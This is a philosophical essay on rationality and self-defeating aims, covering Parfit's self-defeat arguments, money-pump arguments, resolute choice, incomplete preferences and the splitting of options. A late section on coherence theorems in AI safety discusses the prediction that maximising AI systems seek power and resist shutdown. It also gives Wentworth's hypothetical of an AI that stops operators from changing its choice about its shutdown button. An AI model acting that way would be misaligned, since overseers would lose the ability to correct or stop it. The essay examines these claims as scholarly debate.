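Fullhart holds more generally that direct self-defeat is not by itself a reason to reject any theory of what people ought to do all things considered.

Fullhart answers the charge that such theories contradict themselves. Andy ought to inform and Betty ought to inform, but it seems that the two of them ought not both to inform, so whatever they do, they will do something they ought not to. Fullhart replies that these judgments concern different sets of options. When Andy asks what he ought to do, his options are to inform or stay silent, and Betty's choice is part of his circumstances. When someone asks what the two of them ought to do, the options are combinations, such as both informing or both staying silent. Fullhart calls the first way of judging the Act Perspective and the second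 the Pattern Perspective. Judgments from the two perspectives can differ without contradiction, just as the nobleman can consistently think it best to give at each age and better to give nothing than to give twice.

A consistent theory might still be useless to Andy, who has to do one thing or the other. Fullhart answers that only the Act Perspective should guide action, because it uses more of what the agent knows. He compares the two perspectives to advisers with the same values, one of whom ignores a fact that everybody in the room knows. It makes sense to listen to the adviser who takes the fact into account, even if everything the other one says is true.

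His clearest example is a dictatorship in which 100,000 people wear bracelets that let the government track and shock them. One Friday afternoon the bracelets stop working for a few minutes. The regime will fall if everyone takes theirs off and revolts, but if anyone hesitates, the revolt will fail and the government will torture those who took part for years and then execute them. The citizens have no time to talk to each other. It would be best if they all revolted, but among 100,000 people somebody is almost certain to lose their nerve, or to expect somebody else to, so each citizen should keep her bracelet on.

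Fullhart seems right about this, but the citizen's case differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma. A citizen who could count on all the others ought to join them, whereas Andy does better by informing even if he is sure that Betty will stay silent. Fullhart also points out that Andy can't choose for both of them. Recommending silence because it is better for both to stay silent than for both to inform treats an outcome that needs Betty's help as if Andy could pick it alone. Fullhart adds that people's sense that Andy should cooperate may come from ordinary life, where people meet again and can reward or punish each other. Under those conditions, Andy would have a selfish reason to cooperate, and the Act Perspective would take account of it.

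The argument is harder to accept when it concerns one's own future choices rather than another person's. In a standard example, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to comment on a student's job talk and has plenty of time. He also knows that if he agrees, he will watch films instead and the talk will go terribly. If he declines, a colleague will give mediocre comments on time and the talk will be mediocre. On the Act Perspective, he should decline. Some philosophers object that a person who treats his own future choices as facts to plan around is evading responsibility for them.

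Fullhart accepts that the professor is responsible. The professor should decline, given what he is going to do, but the student may still blame him for not writing comments he could easily have written. The Pattern Perspective therefore matters for blame, though not for advice. If Fullhart is right, the professor's failure gives people grounds to criticise him, but not his wish that the student do well.

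### Sticking to a plan

Many philosophers think that an agent can influence its own future as well as predict it. They often argue from a case devised by Warren Quinn, in which a man is attached to a machine that runs an electric current through him at settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he can stay at the same setting or go up by one and receive $10,000. Each increase in the current is so slight that he always prefers to take the money. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly give it all back to have the machine off.

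At every step this "self-torturer" did what he preferred. Most philosophers who discuss him conclude that he should have stopped before the end. Quinn, Michael Bratman and Chrisoula Andreou hold that he should form a plan to stop at some point and keep to it. Edward McClennen defended a similar idea, "resolute choice", in which an agent adopts a plan and carries it out even when, without the plan, it would prefer to do something else. On these views, the man's mistake lies in deciding afresh each week, not in wanting money and comfort.

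Fullhart doubts that a plan can help. Suppose the man plans to stop at 400 because he prefers the money and discomfort there to having no money at 0. To follow this plan, he must disregard his preference for 401 over 400. Comparing 400 only with 0 also gives special importance to the place where he happened to start. Suppose he had started at 500 instead, and could go up to 1,000, then move to 0 and continue up to 499. He would have the same options and preferences, but a comparison with his starting point might favor a different place to stop. His preferences run in a circle, so wherever he stops, he prefers some other setting. Fullhart concludes that "there is no possible world in which he gets what he wants".

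No plan satisfies all of the man's preferences, but some are much worse for him than others. If he stops at 400, he misses a step he would slightly have preferred to take, whereas if he goes on to 1,000, he ends up in agony he would pay $10 million to escape. A plan that avoids the agony seems worth having, even if nothing in his preferences makes 400 a better place to stop than 399. The Self-Torturer is therefore weaker support for Fullhart than the dictatorship, where no citizen can make a plan for all the others.

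The case is also a poor basis for condemning an aim. If the man's preferences are at fault, it is because they cannot all be satisfied together. Critics usually support this charge of inconsistency with a money pump, a series of trades that would leave such a person with what he started with but less money.

Philosophers also dispute whether plans can bind anyone. *Diachronic Norms of Rationality* distinguishes requirements that apply at a single time from requirements that apply across time, which a person could break while being coherent at every moment. Brian Hedden, who adapted the nobleman's case from one of Parfit's, holds that no fundamental requirements apply across time. If he is right, a man who abandons last week's plan can be irrational only because of something wrong with his attitudes this week.

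David Gauthier made a comparable case for cooperation between people. He argued that a rational person will cooperate with others who are willing to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them, because people can often tell who is likely to cheat and will keep cheats out of profitable agreements. The case of the man stranded in the desert, who couldn't convince a driver that he would pay for a lift, shows the appeal of this argument. He would have got home if he had been trustworthy, so it was rational for him to become trustworthy. A supporter of Gauthier's approach infers that it would also be rational for him to pay once he was home.

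Parfit rejects that inference, using a story about two men on an island who cannot lie to each other. One has a bomb and has become someone who always carries out his threats, so he makes the other his slave. The slave's best way out is to visibly become someone who always ignores threats, because threatening him will then be pointless. He does this and goes free. Then the first man forgets about the change and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The former slave ignores him, and both die. Parfit says it was rational to acquire the disposition but not to refuse the coconut, so a disposition can be worth having even if some of the acts it leads to are irrational.

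Gauthier's later work suggests separating the two cases by asking whether a person who carries out a plan does better than if he had never adopted it. The man from the desert does better, because he is home, though poorer, but the former slave does not, because his life as a slave was still worth living. Parfit could reply that the man at home would do better still by keeping his money. They disagree about whether to compare paying with never having promised or with keeping the money now. Both comparisons use the man's own aims, so we cannot use an internal standard to choose between them.

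### Morality as a code for everyone

Parfit thinks that direct self-defeat refutes a widely held theory he calls common-sense morality, which holds, among other things, that people have special duties to their own children, parents, friends, clients and others close to them. Suppose that two parents cannot communicate, and each can save either her own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. Common-sense morality requires each to protect her own child. If both do so, both children suffer the greater harm.

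Parfit thinks that larger versions of this dilemma are common. Poor fishermen can each feed their own children slightly better by not limiting their catch, but if none of them limits it, the stocks decline and all the children are much worse fed. He proposes that people should stop giving priority to their own in such cases, provided that enough others do the same. "Enough" here means the smallest number of fishermen who, by all limiting their catches, would leave even their own children better fed than if nobody had.

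Parfit allows exceptions where the change would mean losing too much love. If two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of her own or three of the other's, loving parents will probably each save one of their own. They will then have saved two children when they could have saved six. He thinks it better on the whole that parents go on loving their children in this way.

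He argues that common-sense morality needs revising, though the Self-interest Theory does not, because on most views morality is an answer to the question "How should we all act?" Such an answer has to work when everyone follows it. He adds that common-sense morality comes close to recommending the revision. If the two parents could talk, it would require each to promise to help the other's child on condition that the other did the same, since making that bargain would be the best thing each could do for her own child.

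Fullhart grants, for the sake of argument, that morality is a code for everyone, and asks what follows for Andy. Morality requires him to stay silent, while self-interest favors informing. If self-defeat is a defect only in moral theories, showing that self-interest would make a bad moral theory doesn't show what Andy ought to do all things considered. The more conditions a critic builds into the idea of morality to guarantee that it can't be self-defeating, the harder it is to show that those conditions apply to every reason for acting. Fullhart notes that Parfit never claims otherwise and gives separate arguments for the importance of morality. Fullhart also cites Ryan Preston-Roedder's objection that a more impartial code might do some harm simply because people accepted it, for instance by denying moral recognition to their special relationships.

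Even if Parfit is right about morality, his revision does not change the parents' aims. They still want their own children to be safe and well fed. The revision changes what they ought to do, and the reason for the change is that each parent's original aim will be better achieved.

The collector is in a similar position. Her broken bottles give her a reason to lock the cupboard, or to care less about bottles if she can, but only because she wants the bottles intact. An internal standard can show that acting on her aim does not achieve it. A critic who wants her to give up the aim because it is not worth achieving needs a different standard to show that.

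## Do guaranteed losses prove that preferences are irrational?

The money pump, a series of trades that critics use against circular preferences like the self-torturer's, is the best-known attempt to show that an agent is irrational by the standard of its own preferences. The agent would gladly make each trade.

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the original example in 1955, and Levy retells it in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014). Mr. S. could be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, but prefers assistant to full, perhaps because each step up in rank is worth $500 to him but two steps are not worth $1,000.

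The head of department knows all this. He plans to make Mr. S. an assistant professor, but offers to make him an associate professor for $25. Mr. S. pays, then pays another $25 to be a full professor instead. The head then points out that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor than a full professor, and offers to arrange this for another $25. After the third payment, Mr. S. is back where he began, $75 poorer, and the head can repeat the offers.

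The critic objects to Mr. S.'s three preferences taken together, so he could answer the objection by changing any one of them. The critic takes no view on whether rank matters more than salary. Mr. S. made every trade because he preferred what he was getting, but he would also have preferred to keep his $75. The argument assumes that he will pay something to get what he prefers. Gustafsson (2022) defends this assumption in *Money-Pump Arguments* by arguing that anyone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, however small.

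### Stopping, planning and keeping to a plan

The philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out that Mr. S. might realize where the trades are leading and stop trading. Mr. S. could do even better if he knew the offers in advance. Gustafsson thinks a fair test has to give him this knowledge, because losing to someone who knows more than you do need not be irrational.

Suppose Mr. S. starts as a full professor. He knows that the head will offer him the assistant post for nothing, then the associate post for nothing, then the full professorship again for $25. Reasoning backwards, he sees that he would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave him a full professor with $25 less. He would rather be an assistant professor than that, so he accepts the first offer, refuses the second and pays nothing.

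Decision theorists responded with pumps that work on people who plan ahead. Some of these assumed that a person would go on trusting her own rationality even after she had acted irrationally, which is implausible. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, observe that this worry disappears if every choice that backward reasoning recommends would end the series at once. Gustafsson's "Upfront Money Pump" has this form. Here it is with Mr. S. as a full professor:

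| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | He stays a full professor but pays $25 | He gets the second offer |
| Second | He becomes an associate professor | He gets the third offer |
| Third | He becomes an assistant professor | He stays a full professor and pays nothing |

He would accept the third offer, since he prefers assistant to full. Refusing the second would therefore make him an assistant professor, so he would accept that one too. Refusing the first would then make him an associate professor, and he would rather be a full professor with $25 less. So he accepts the first offer and pays $25 for a job he could have kept by refusing all three. Planning ahead doesn't prevent the loss, because he foresees that he would accept the later offers if he refused the first.

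He could still decide at the outset to refuse all three offers and then stick to that decision, which is McClennen's resolute choice. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) shows how this might work for someone whose successive selves cooperate, either by ruling out certain decisions or by following, within limits, what earlier selves recommended. Such a person can avoid dominated strategies (plans certain to turn out worse than another available plan) without having the preferences that orthodox theory requires.

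Gustafsson rejects this escape. Mr. S. prefers to accept the third offer when it comes. If his preferences already reflect everything he cares about, then refusing means choosing what he likes less, which seems irrational. Making the plan may have changed his preferences, but then he had to give up the circular ones to keep his money, and in Gustafsson's words "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". Or Mr. S. may now care about sticking to his plans, but Gustafsson replies that having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it.

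These replies rely on the principle that only what can still happen bears on what it is rational to choose now, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. McClennen rejects this principle. Their dispute resembles the one between Parfit and Gauthier over whether a man who has been driven home should pay the driver, and the loss of money does not settle the dispute. A resolute Mr. S. loses nothing, so a critic who still calls him irrational is objecting that he refused an offer he liked, not that he paid for what he already had.

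### What the loss is meant to reveal

Many philosophers think the lost money isn't what matters in these arguments. David Lewis said this about the Dutch book, a related argument about beliefs. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it won't. She will think $6 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, and also for one that pays $10 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $12 and is certain to get back $10.

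Lewis remarked that few people go around offering bets that guarantee a loss, and that anyone who sees such a person coming can refuse to deal with him. But a person who could fall for such a scheme has two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the same transaction, which is irrational whether or not she ever loses money.

It is less clear that Mr. S. contradicts himself. The woman with the tickets holds beliefs that can't all be accurate, but on Hume's view preferences represent nothing and so can't be inaccurate. Mr. S. also doesn't have opposed preferences about any one pair of jobs. He does seem to value one exchange in two ways, since he would pay to go from assistant to full professor by way of associate, and would also pay to go directly from full professor back to assistant. But this is a contradiction only if two successive swaps must be worth the same to him as a single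 swap with the same result, and someone with circular preferences need not accept that.

In 2013 Gustafsson tried to show the fault directly by removing the trades. Mr. S. chooses once, from all three jobs. Whichever he takes, he prefers one of the others, so he can't make a choice he is satisfied with. Since nobody is exploiting him, refusing to trade or making a plan doesn't help.

Levy objects that Mr. S.'s preferences are about pairs of jobs and don't determine what he prefers when all three are on offer. He might then choose at random, or see the jobs differently. People often choose this way, as does John Broome's Maurice, whose choice of holiday depends on what he would be turning down. Levy argues that the point holds even for someone who must treat job C the same way whether the alternative is A or B, because such a person can still regard C differently when both are available, and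 can then happily take A.

Levy is right that there is a gap in the argument, but it is hard to see why Mr. S., who prefers an assistant professorship to a full one, should change that preference when someone mentions a third job. If he can give a reason, the critic has to judge whether it is a good one, which means assessing what Mr. S. cares about as well as whether his preferences are consistent. If he can't, he still hasn't contradicted himself, though most people would find his preferences very odd.

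### From circles to expected utility

Avoiding circular preferences is a modest requirement. Decision theorists have used money pumps to defend a much stronger one, that a rational agent maximises expected utility. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Most of the examples below are Gustafsson's.

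| Axiom | What it requires | Preferences that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or finds them exactly equal. | Someone can't rank an apple against an orange, and adding a cent to either doesn't help. |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. | Someone can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or two and three, and so doesn't mind which she gets, but prefers three lumps to one. |
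| Independence | A preference between two options survives when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. | Someone prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse. | Someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not risk any chance of death for the second bar. |

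Gustafsson sets out to show that a rational agent must satisfy all four, and offers a money pump for each of the first three. The one for independence works like the Upfront Money Pump. Suppose the woman in the third row has a ticket that gives her a two-in-three chance of reaching a coin toss for $3 million. Before the draw, a dealer tells her that if she reaches the coin toss, he will offer her a sure $1 million in its place, unless she pays him a small fee now. She knows she would accept the $1 million, so not paying would turn her ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She would rather pay the fee and keep her current ticket, so she pays. But she could have kept the ticket without paying, by refusing the fee and then turning down the $1 million.

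Gustafsson can show only that some people who violate continuity would pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in their chances. He calls this almost a money-pump argument.

Some violations of independence come from moral principles. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes giving AI systems absolute prohibitions, and models such a prohibition with an agent who must not run a serious risk of killing but may ignore a small enough risk. In his example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its hundred chambers is loaded. Pulling the trigger will kill Amber but save many other people if the loaded chamber is next, and will only frighten her otherwise. If Ronnie knew that the gun would fire, his duty would forbid him to shoot, and if he knew that it wouldn't, he would have no reason to scare her. But if he doesn't know, and a 1% risk is small enough to ignore, the chance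 of saving many lives may make it right to pull the trigger.

Ronnie might therefore pay someone not to tell him which chamber is loaded, although he could have listened for free and fired anyway. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* counts paying to avoid information as a clear case of a dominated strategy. Barrington nevertheless argues that systems like Ronnie would not be irrational and that their surroundings would not push them to give up their duties. Someone who thinks killing is absolutely wrong may well prefer to pay the occasional fee.

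Gustafsson's pumps also rely on premises about choices made in sequence. One is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free, which few people would deny. Another, separability, is more controversial. A further premise is that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent to act irrationally in any possible situation, however unlikely, because whether someone is rational should not depend on luck.

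This last premise distinguishes money-pump arguments from arguments that preferences are self-defeating. Gustafsson says he is not trying to show that circular preferences are likely to do harm. Mr. S. may never meet a corrupt head of department, and may be content with his preferences until he retires. The bottle collector breaks bottles every year, even though her preferences may be consistent. To show that an agent's preferences are self-defeating, a money-pump argument also needs evidence about the situations the agent will meet. Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, has doubted whether an agent with incoherent preferences has any reason to reform them.

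Gustafsson also has to distinguish exploitation, in which someone pays for what they could have kept for free, from merely missing something better. Someone might face an endless series of offers, each of which adds to their money. They can stop at any point and keep their gains, but if they never stop, they must give everything back and pay a fee. Wherever they stop, they would have gained more by stopping later, so every available plan is certain to turn out worse than some other plan, even if nobody would criticise their preferences. Gustafsson concludes that only exploitation, not passing up a sure gain, is a sign of irrationality.

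### Options that an agent can't rank

Completeness is the weak point of this programme, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the version of independence that the theorem needs all assume it. Without that assumption, his money pumps still count against cyclic preferences and some violations of independence, but an agent can avoid both without maximising expected utility.

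An earlier paper by Gustafsson, *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, discusses a person comparing a career in law with a career as a clarinettist, who doesn't want to judge either to be at least as good as the other. She might be exactly indifferent, and there is a way to check. If she is, an extra $100 for the lawyer will tip the balance. If she still can't choose, her preferences are incomplete. (They might instead be indeterminate, and the paper argues that the difference is crucial to the money pump for transitivity.)

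van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, examine this test and two variants of it. They work out exactly when such arguments reveal incompleteness, and find that they need not show any problem for rational choice. Someone who can't rank law against music can still choose either, knowing that she doesn't prefer the other.

But she may be vulnerable to a simple money pump. Call the law career A, the same career with $100 less A-minus, and the music career B. She prefers A to A-minus but can't rank either against B. Suppose she has A and someone offers her B for it. She may accept, since she doesn't prefer A to B. If he then offers her A-minus for B, she may accept again, since she doesn't prefer B to A-minus. She would then have A-minus, when she could have kept A.

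Unlike Mr. S., she wanted neither trade, though her preferences allowed both. She can avoid the loss by following a simple rule against choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. When she took B, she turned down A, and A-minus is worse than A, so she keeps B.

The rule never makes her act against a preference, provided that she knows what offers are coming and her strict preferences are transitive. Suppose it did, after she had turned down A. She would then have two options, one that the rule forbids because it is worse than A and another that she likes even less. By transitivity, both would be worse than A, so if she had been thinking ahead, she would not have turned A down to reach them.

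Gustafsson agrees that this simple pump can be avoided, and offers a more elaborate one. The woman again has the law career, and knows that she will get these offers in turn until she accepts one:

| Offer | What she gets if she accepts |
|---|---|
| First | Law, and she pays $100 |
| Second | Law, and she pays $200 |
| Third | Music, for nothing |
| Fourth | Music, and she pays $100 |

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the law career and pays nothing. At the fourth offer, she could rationally go either way, since she can't rank music with $100 less against law. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving her with music and $100 less, which is worse than taking music now, and can't lead to anything she prefers to music. So she should accept the third offer. This means the second offer is in effect a choice between law with $200 less and music, and again she could go either way.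 Refusing the first offer therefore risks losing $200 instead of $100 and can't lead to anything she prefers to law with $100 less, so she pays the $100.

This reasoning assumes that her own later choice is a danger. But if she follows the rule, she knows that once she has refused free music, she will not pay $100 for it, so she can say no four times and keep her job and her money.

Gustafsson recognises that a requirement to keep to one's plan unless one prefers to depart from it would block his argument, but he asks what would be irrational about departing. By the fourth offer, free music is no longer available, and her earlier refusal of it is a sunk cost. He also holds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so her confidence that she will refuse doesn't help her.

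But she can follow her plan even if departing from it wouldn't be irrational. She only has to refuse the fourth offer, which her preferences allow. Gustafsson may have shown that someone who regards both accepting and refusing that offer as permissible ought to take precautions, but he has not shown that incomplete preferences force anyone to lose money.

### Is there a theorem?

Writers on AI safety have often said that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must either behave as if it maximised expected utility or pursue dominated strategies. They used this claim to predict that advanced AI systems will be maximisers, and so will probably seek power and resist being shut down. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments are, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete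 class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley proposed the rule about options already turned down to show that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the money pumps for completeness.

One critic replied that every theorem has assumptions and that a summary in plain English can't list them all. He proved that an agent has no circular preferences if it puts a price on every possible switch and nobody can money-pump it. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences. An agent that can price every switch already has complete preferences. By the end, the two agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake.

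In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) formalised the rule and proved that an agent following it avoids sure losses and never misses a sure gain, as long as its preferences contain no circle with a strict preference in it. The agent looks at the plans still open to it and discards any that another plan beats, along with any it finds exactly as good as a discarded one. It then picks a remaining plan that none of the other remaining plans beat earlier. The proof covers decisions with finitely many plans, which excludes the endless series of offers. It also holds under uncertainty, and the agent never has to choose something it likes less.

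A natural worry is that the rule in effect completes the agent's preferences. Once the woman has turned down law for music, she will always refuse law with $100 less, just as she would if she preferred music. Petersen compares her to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule has set off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but its choice was still arbitrary. When an agent discovers options it had never thought of, the rule can force it to treat some unranked options as if it had ranked them. Petersen proved that this effect is limited, and that some choices stay arbitrary however many decisions the agent faces.

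In a comment on Petersen's article, John Wentworth objected that the agent just completes its preferences at the start. An AI system that couldn't rank having its shutdown button pressed against leaving it unpressed might pick one of the two at the outset, and then stop its operators from changing the result. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems safe, but it doesn't show that such preferences are irrational, because the agent in Wentworth's example still loses nothing, judged by its own preferences.

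In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) draw on Thornley and Petersen to argue that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. One of their objections is that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable.

Incomplete preferences may still have drawbacks that no money pump reveals. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, independence conflicts with the principle that one should prefer one gamble to another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Someone who abandons completeness may therefore have to abandon independence too. Lederman suggests doing so to resolve the conflict.

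The notion of a guaranteed loss also becomes less clear. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets a contract for the law career and which gets one for the music career, then adds $100 to the left-hand box. The left-hand box gives the woman the same chance of each career as the right-hand box, plus $100, so a principle called stochastic dominance requires her to prefer it. But however the coin landed, the boxes hold different careers, and she can't rank either career against the other with $100 added. A rival principle, statewise maximality, therefore lets her take either box. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) argues for stochastic dominance. If this argument is right, it would be irrational for her to prefer the right-hand box or to have no preference, even though she can be sure that it doesn't hold anything she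 likes less than what is in the left-hand box.

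## Can consistency alone rule out any set of values?

Mr. S.'s preferences run in a circle only if the full professorship he would pay to get is the same thing as the one he would pay to give up. Suppose he says they are different, because being a full professor feels like a triumph when he could have been an associate professor, and like a waste of money when he could have had the assistant professor's higher salary. His preferences then don't run in a circle, because he is ranking four things, with the triumph first and the waste last.

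We can't use a consistency rule to show that Mr. S. is inconsistent until we decide whether that difference counts. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) uses this difficulty to argue that nobody can remain a moderate Humean, though the position is popular. Humeans, in his sense, think that no single preference is irrational. Extreme Humeans think the same of combinations of preferences, while moderate Humeans think some combinations are irrational. Examples are circular preferences, and preferring one act to another despite wanting the other's result more and having no other interest in either act.

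### Splitting an option in two

His example is Maurice, who is choosing a holiday:

| Choice | What Maurice prefers | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home | Sightseeing bores him. |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Mountains frighten him. |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering | Staying at home would be cowardly. |

These preferences form a circle, but Maurice can explain them. Choosing Rome over the mountains looks cultured, so he worries about cowardice only when the alternative to the mountains is staying at home. The usual defense removes the circle by splitting "home" into two options. From best to worst, he then ranks staying at home after turning down Rome, going to Rome, going mountaineering, and staying at home after turning down the mountains.

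It would be too strict to forbid people from counting the same choice as a different option when the alternative changes. Amartya Sen described a guest who chooses between two pieces of fruit, knowing that the host will eat the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. These choices form a cycle, so the guest's politeness is irrational unless taking the big apple and leaving an orange is a different option from taking it and leaving a small apple.

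Letting people split options whenever they like is no better, because the rule against circles then forbids nothing. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives a recipe that works on any circle. Write A ≻ B for "the agent prefers A to B", and suppose that someone has the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Replace A with two options, "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". The preferences become:

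A (when the alternative is B) ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A (when the alternative is C)

The recipe works even for Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. Herb seems plainly irrational, but his preferences are consistent if he counts "Fiat rather than Renault" and "Fiat rather than Volkswagen" as different investments.

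Broome concludes that there must be limits on splitting outcomes, and he suggests two. The first counts outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets people split outcomes freely but requires them to be indifferent between any two that do not differ in such a way. Either limit rules out Herb's preferences, assuming that it isn't rational to care which other shares were on offer. Either limit allows Maurice's preferences if refusing the mountains really is cowardly, since on Broome's view the cowardice makes the holiday at home worse.

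But both limits imply that some preferences are irrational on their own, which a Humean denies. To remain a Humean, she has to reject both limits, but then she has to allow every pattern of preferences and is no longer moderate.

It is hard to say which differences pass Broome's test. In Filipović's variation, Maurice's reason is that if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly after refusing to go up one. To decide whether this feeling counts, Broome has to know whether it makes the holiday worse, and it is hard to see how he could settle that without first deciding whether Maurice's preference is reasonable. If Broome rules that silliness does not count, Maurice can ask why he should choose the holiday he likes less to satisfy a rule.

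### Taking the agent's word for it

The philosopher James Dreier tried to limit splitting by using only the agent's own preferences. He would ask Maurice to imagine choosing between mountaineering and a holiday at home that involves no more cowardice than staying home instead of going to Rome, even though Maurice could never face this choice. Maurice now ranks that holiday above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so he must also prefer it to mountaineering. If he doesn't, splitting "home" has not made him consistent.

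As Filipović points out, Herb can pass this test too, by saying that he likes Fiat-offered-with-Renault better than Volkswagen. People with good reasons can also fail the test. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice. She loves skiing and Rome, but Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. She prefers the mountains to any kind of holiday at home, so she gives the wrong answer to Dreier's question. She needed to split the Rome option instead, but her three choices don't reveal that.

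Mamou defends the moderate Humean in another way. Decision theory assumes that the description of a choice includes everything the agent cares about. A textbook problem about betting on the colour of a ball, for instance, assumes that the bettor wants money and doesn't mind which colour she sees. If "home" covers everything Maurice cares about, his preferences are circular and therefore irrational. If he also cares about cowardice, the correct description contains two kinds of home, and his preferences are fine. He can't say that both descriptions are complete. Decision theory does not determine which one is, and Mamou thinks Broome was wrong to expect it to.

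The same issue arises in an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. Most people would rather save 200 for certain than take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Yet most would also rather take a one-in-three chance that nobody dies than let 400 die for certain. If only the number of deaths matters, the two choices are identical and the usual answers conflict. Mamou notes that someone who calls these people inconsistent is assuming that only the number of deaths matters to them. This assumption is fair, because most people would struggle to say how being saved differs from not dying, but it is still an assumption about what they care about.

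Mamou's reply still allows a critic to show that some agents are inconsistent. If Mr. S. admits that a full professorship is the same to him whatever he turned down, his own admission shows that he is inconsistent. Herb's inconsistency is also easier to show than Filipović allows. Herb's only objective is supposed to be a higher return, and Fiat shares earn the same whichever other shares were on offer. If he thinks otherwise, he is wrong about the stock market. If he doesn't, and a high return is his only final aim, then he doesn't care which other shares were on offer, and he has no grounds for treating Fiat shares as two different options. The critic can show this without taking any view on whether money is worth wanting.

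Herb can still escape by admitting to a second aim, such as never owning Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen. The collector did something similar when she said she had wanted to handle her bottles all along. If Herb sincerely says this, critics can object only to the aim itself.

Mamou grants that someone might still show that certain preferences are irrational at the earlier stage, when people decide how to describe a choice, and proposes a separate theory for that stage. Filipović doubts that such a theory could help the Humean. If it accepts every difference that agents find important, nearly every pattern of preferences will pass, because a person who ranks the same thing in two places usually has some reason. If it rejects some of those differences, it becomes a theory of what is worth caring about. He adds that money pumps can't settle which differences count, because a trader treats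 a ticket home as the same ticket whatever alternative its owner turned down. Filipović would rather keep "home" as one option and accept that people like Maurice can rationally have circular preferences.

### Could all the aims be satisfied?

Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, offer a more general test. They count any collection of attitudes that a person has at one time as coherent if there is a logically possible world in which the person still has the same collection and every attitude in it is satisfied. A belief is satisfied if it is true, and an intention if the person carries it out.

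The last condition covers cases in which an agent lacks an attitude. Suppose a woman intends to conduct her friend's wedding and believes that she can't do so unless she now intends to get ordained, but she doesn't intend to get ordained. Her belief could be true and she could conduct the wedding only in a world where she has that intention. Since she would then have different attitudes from the ones she has now, her current attitudes are incoherent.

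Alex Worsnip proposed that attitudes are incoherent if anyone fully aware of having them together would be disposed to give one up, and if this disposition is part of what it is to have them. Fullhart and Martinez think this leaves out why people give one up, which is that they see the attitudes can't all be satisfied.

Their test is a promising candidate for a neutral standard, since applying it doesn't require judging whether an aim is good. They apply it to a person at a party who wants both to leave and to stay. If she wants to leave to be well rested and to stay to have fun, her attitudes are coherent, because she gets both rest and fun in some possible worlds, such as one where she stays and sleeps late the next day. But if she wants, all things considered, to leave and also wants, all things considered, to stay, no possible world contains everything she wants.

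The test is lenient in some ways. Someone who believes she ought to apologise but doesn't intend to can pass, because her belief could be true even if she doesn't apologise. Many philosophers regard this as a standard example of irrationality, but Fullhart and Martinez are willing to say it isn't incoherence. The Russian nobleman also passes at both twenty and sixty, because the test applies only to the attitudes he holds at one time.

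The consistency test is surprisingly strict in other ways. A mother wants her dying son to live, for his own sake, and knows that he will not. Her wish can't come true if her belief is true, so on the simplest version of the account she is incoherent. Fullhart and Martinez accept this result for anything a person wants for its own sake and believes will not happen. That is hard to accept, since the mother seems to be thinking clearly. They also offer another version, on which a desire is satisfied if its object is desirable, whether or not it comes about. The mother is coherent on that version, but it treats a desire as a kind of representation, and Hume held that desires represent nothing.

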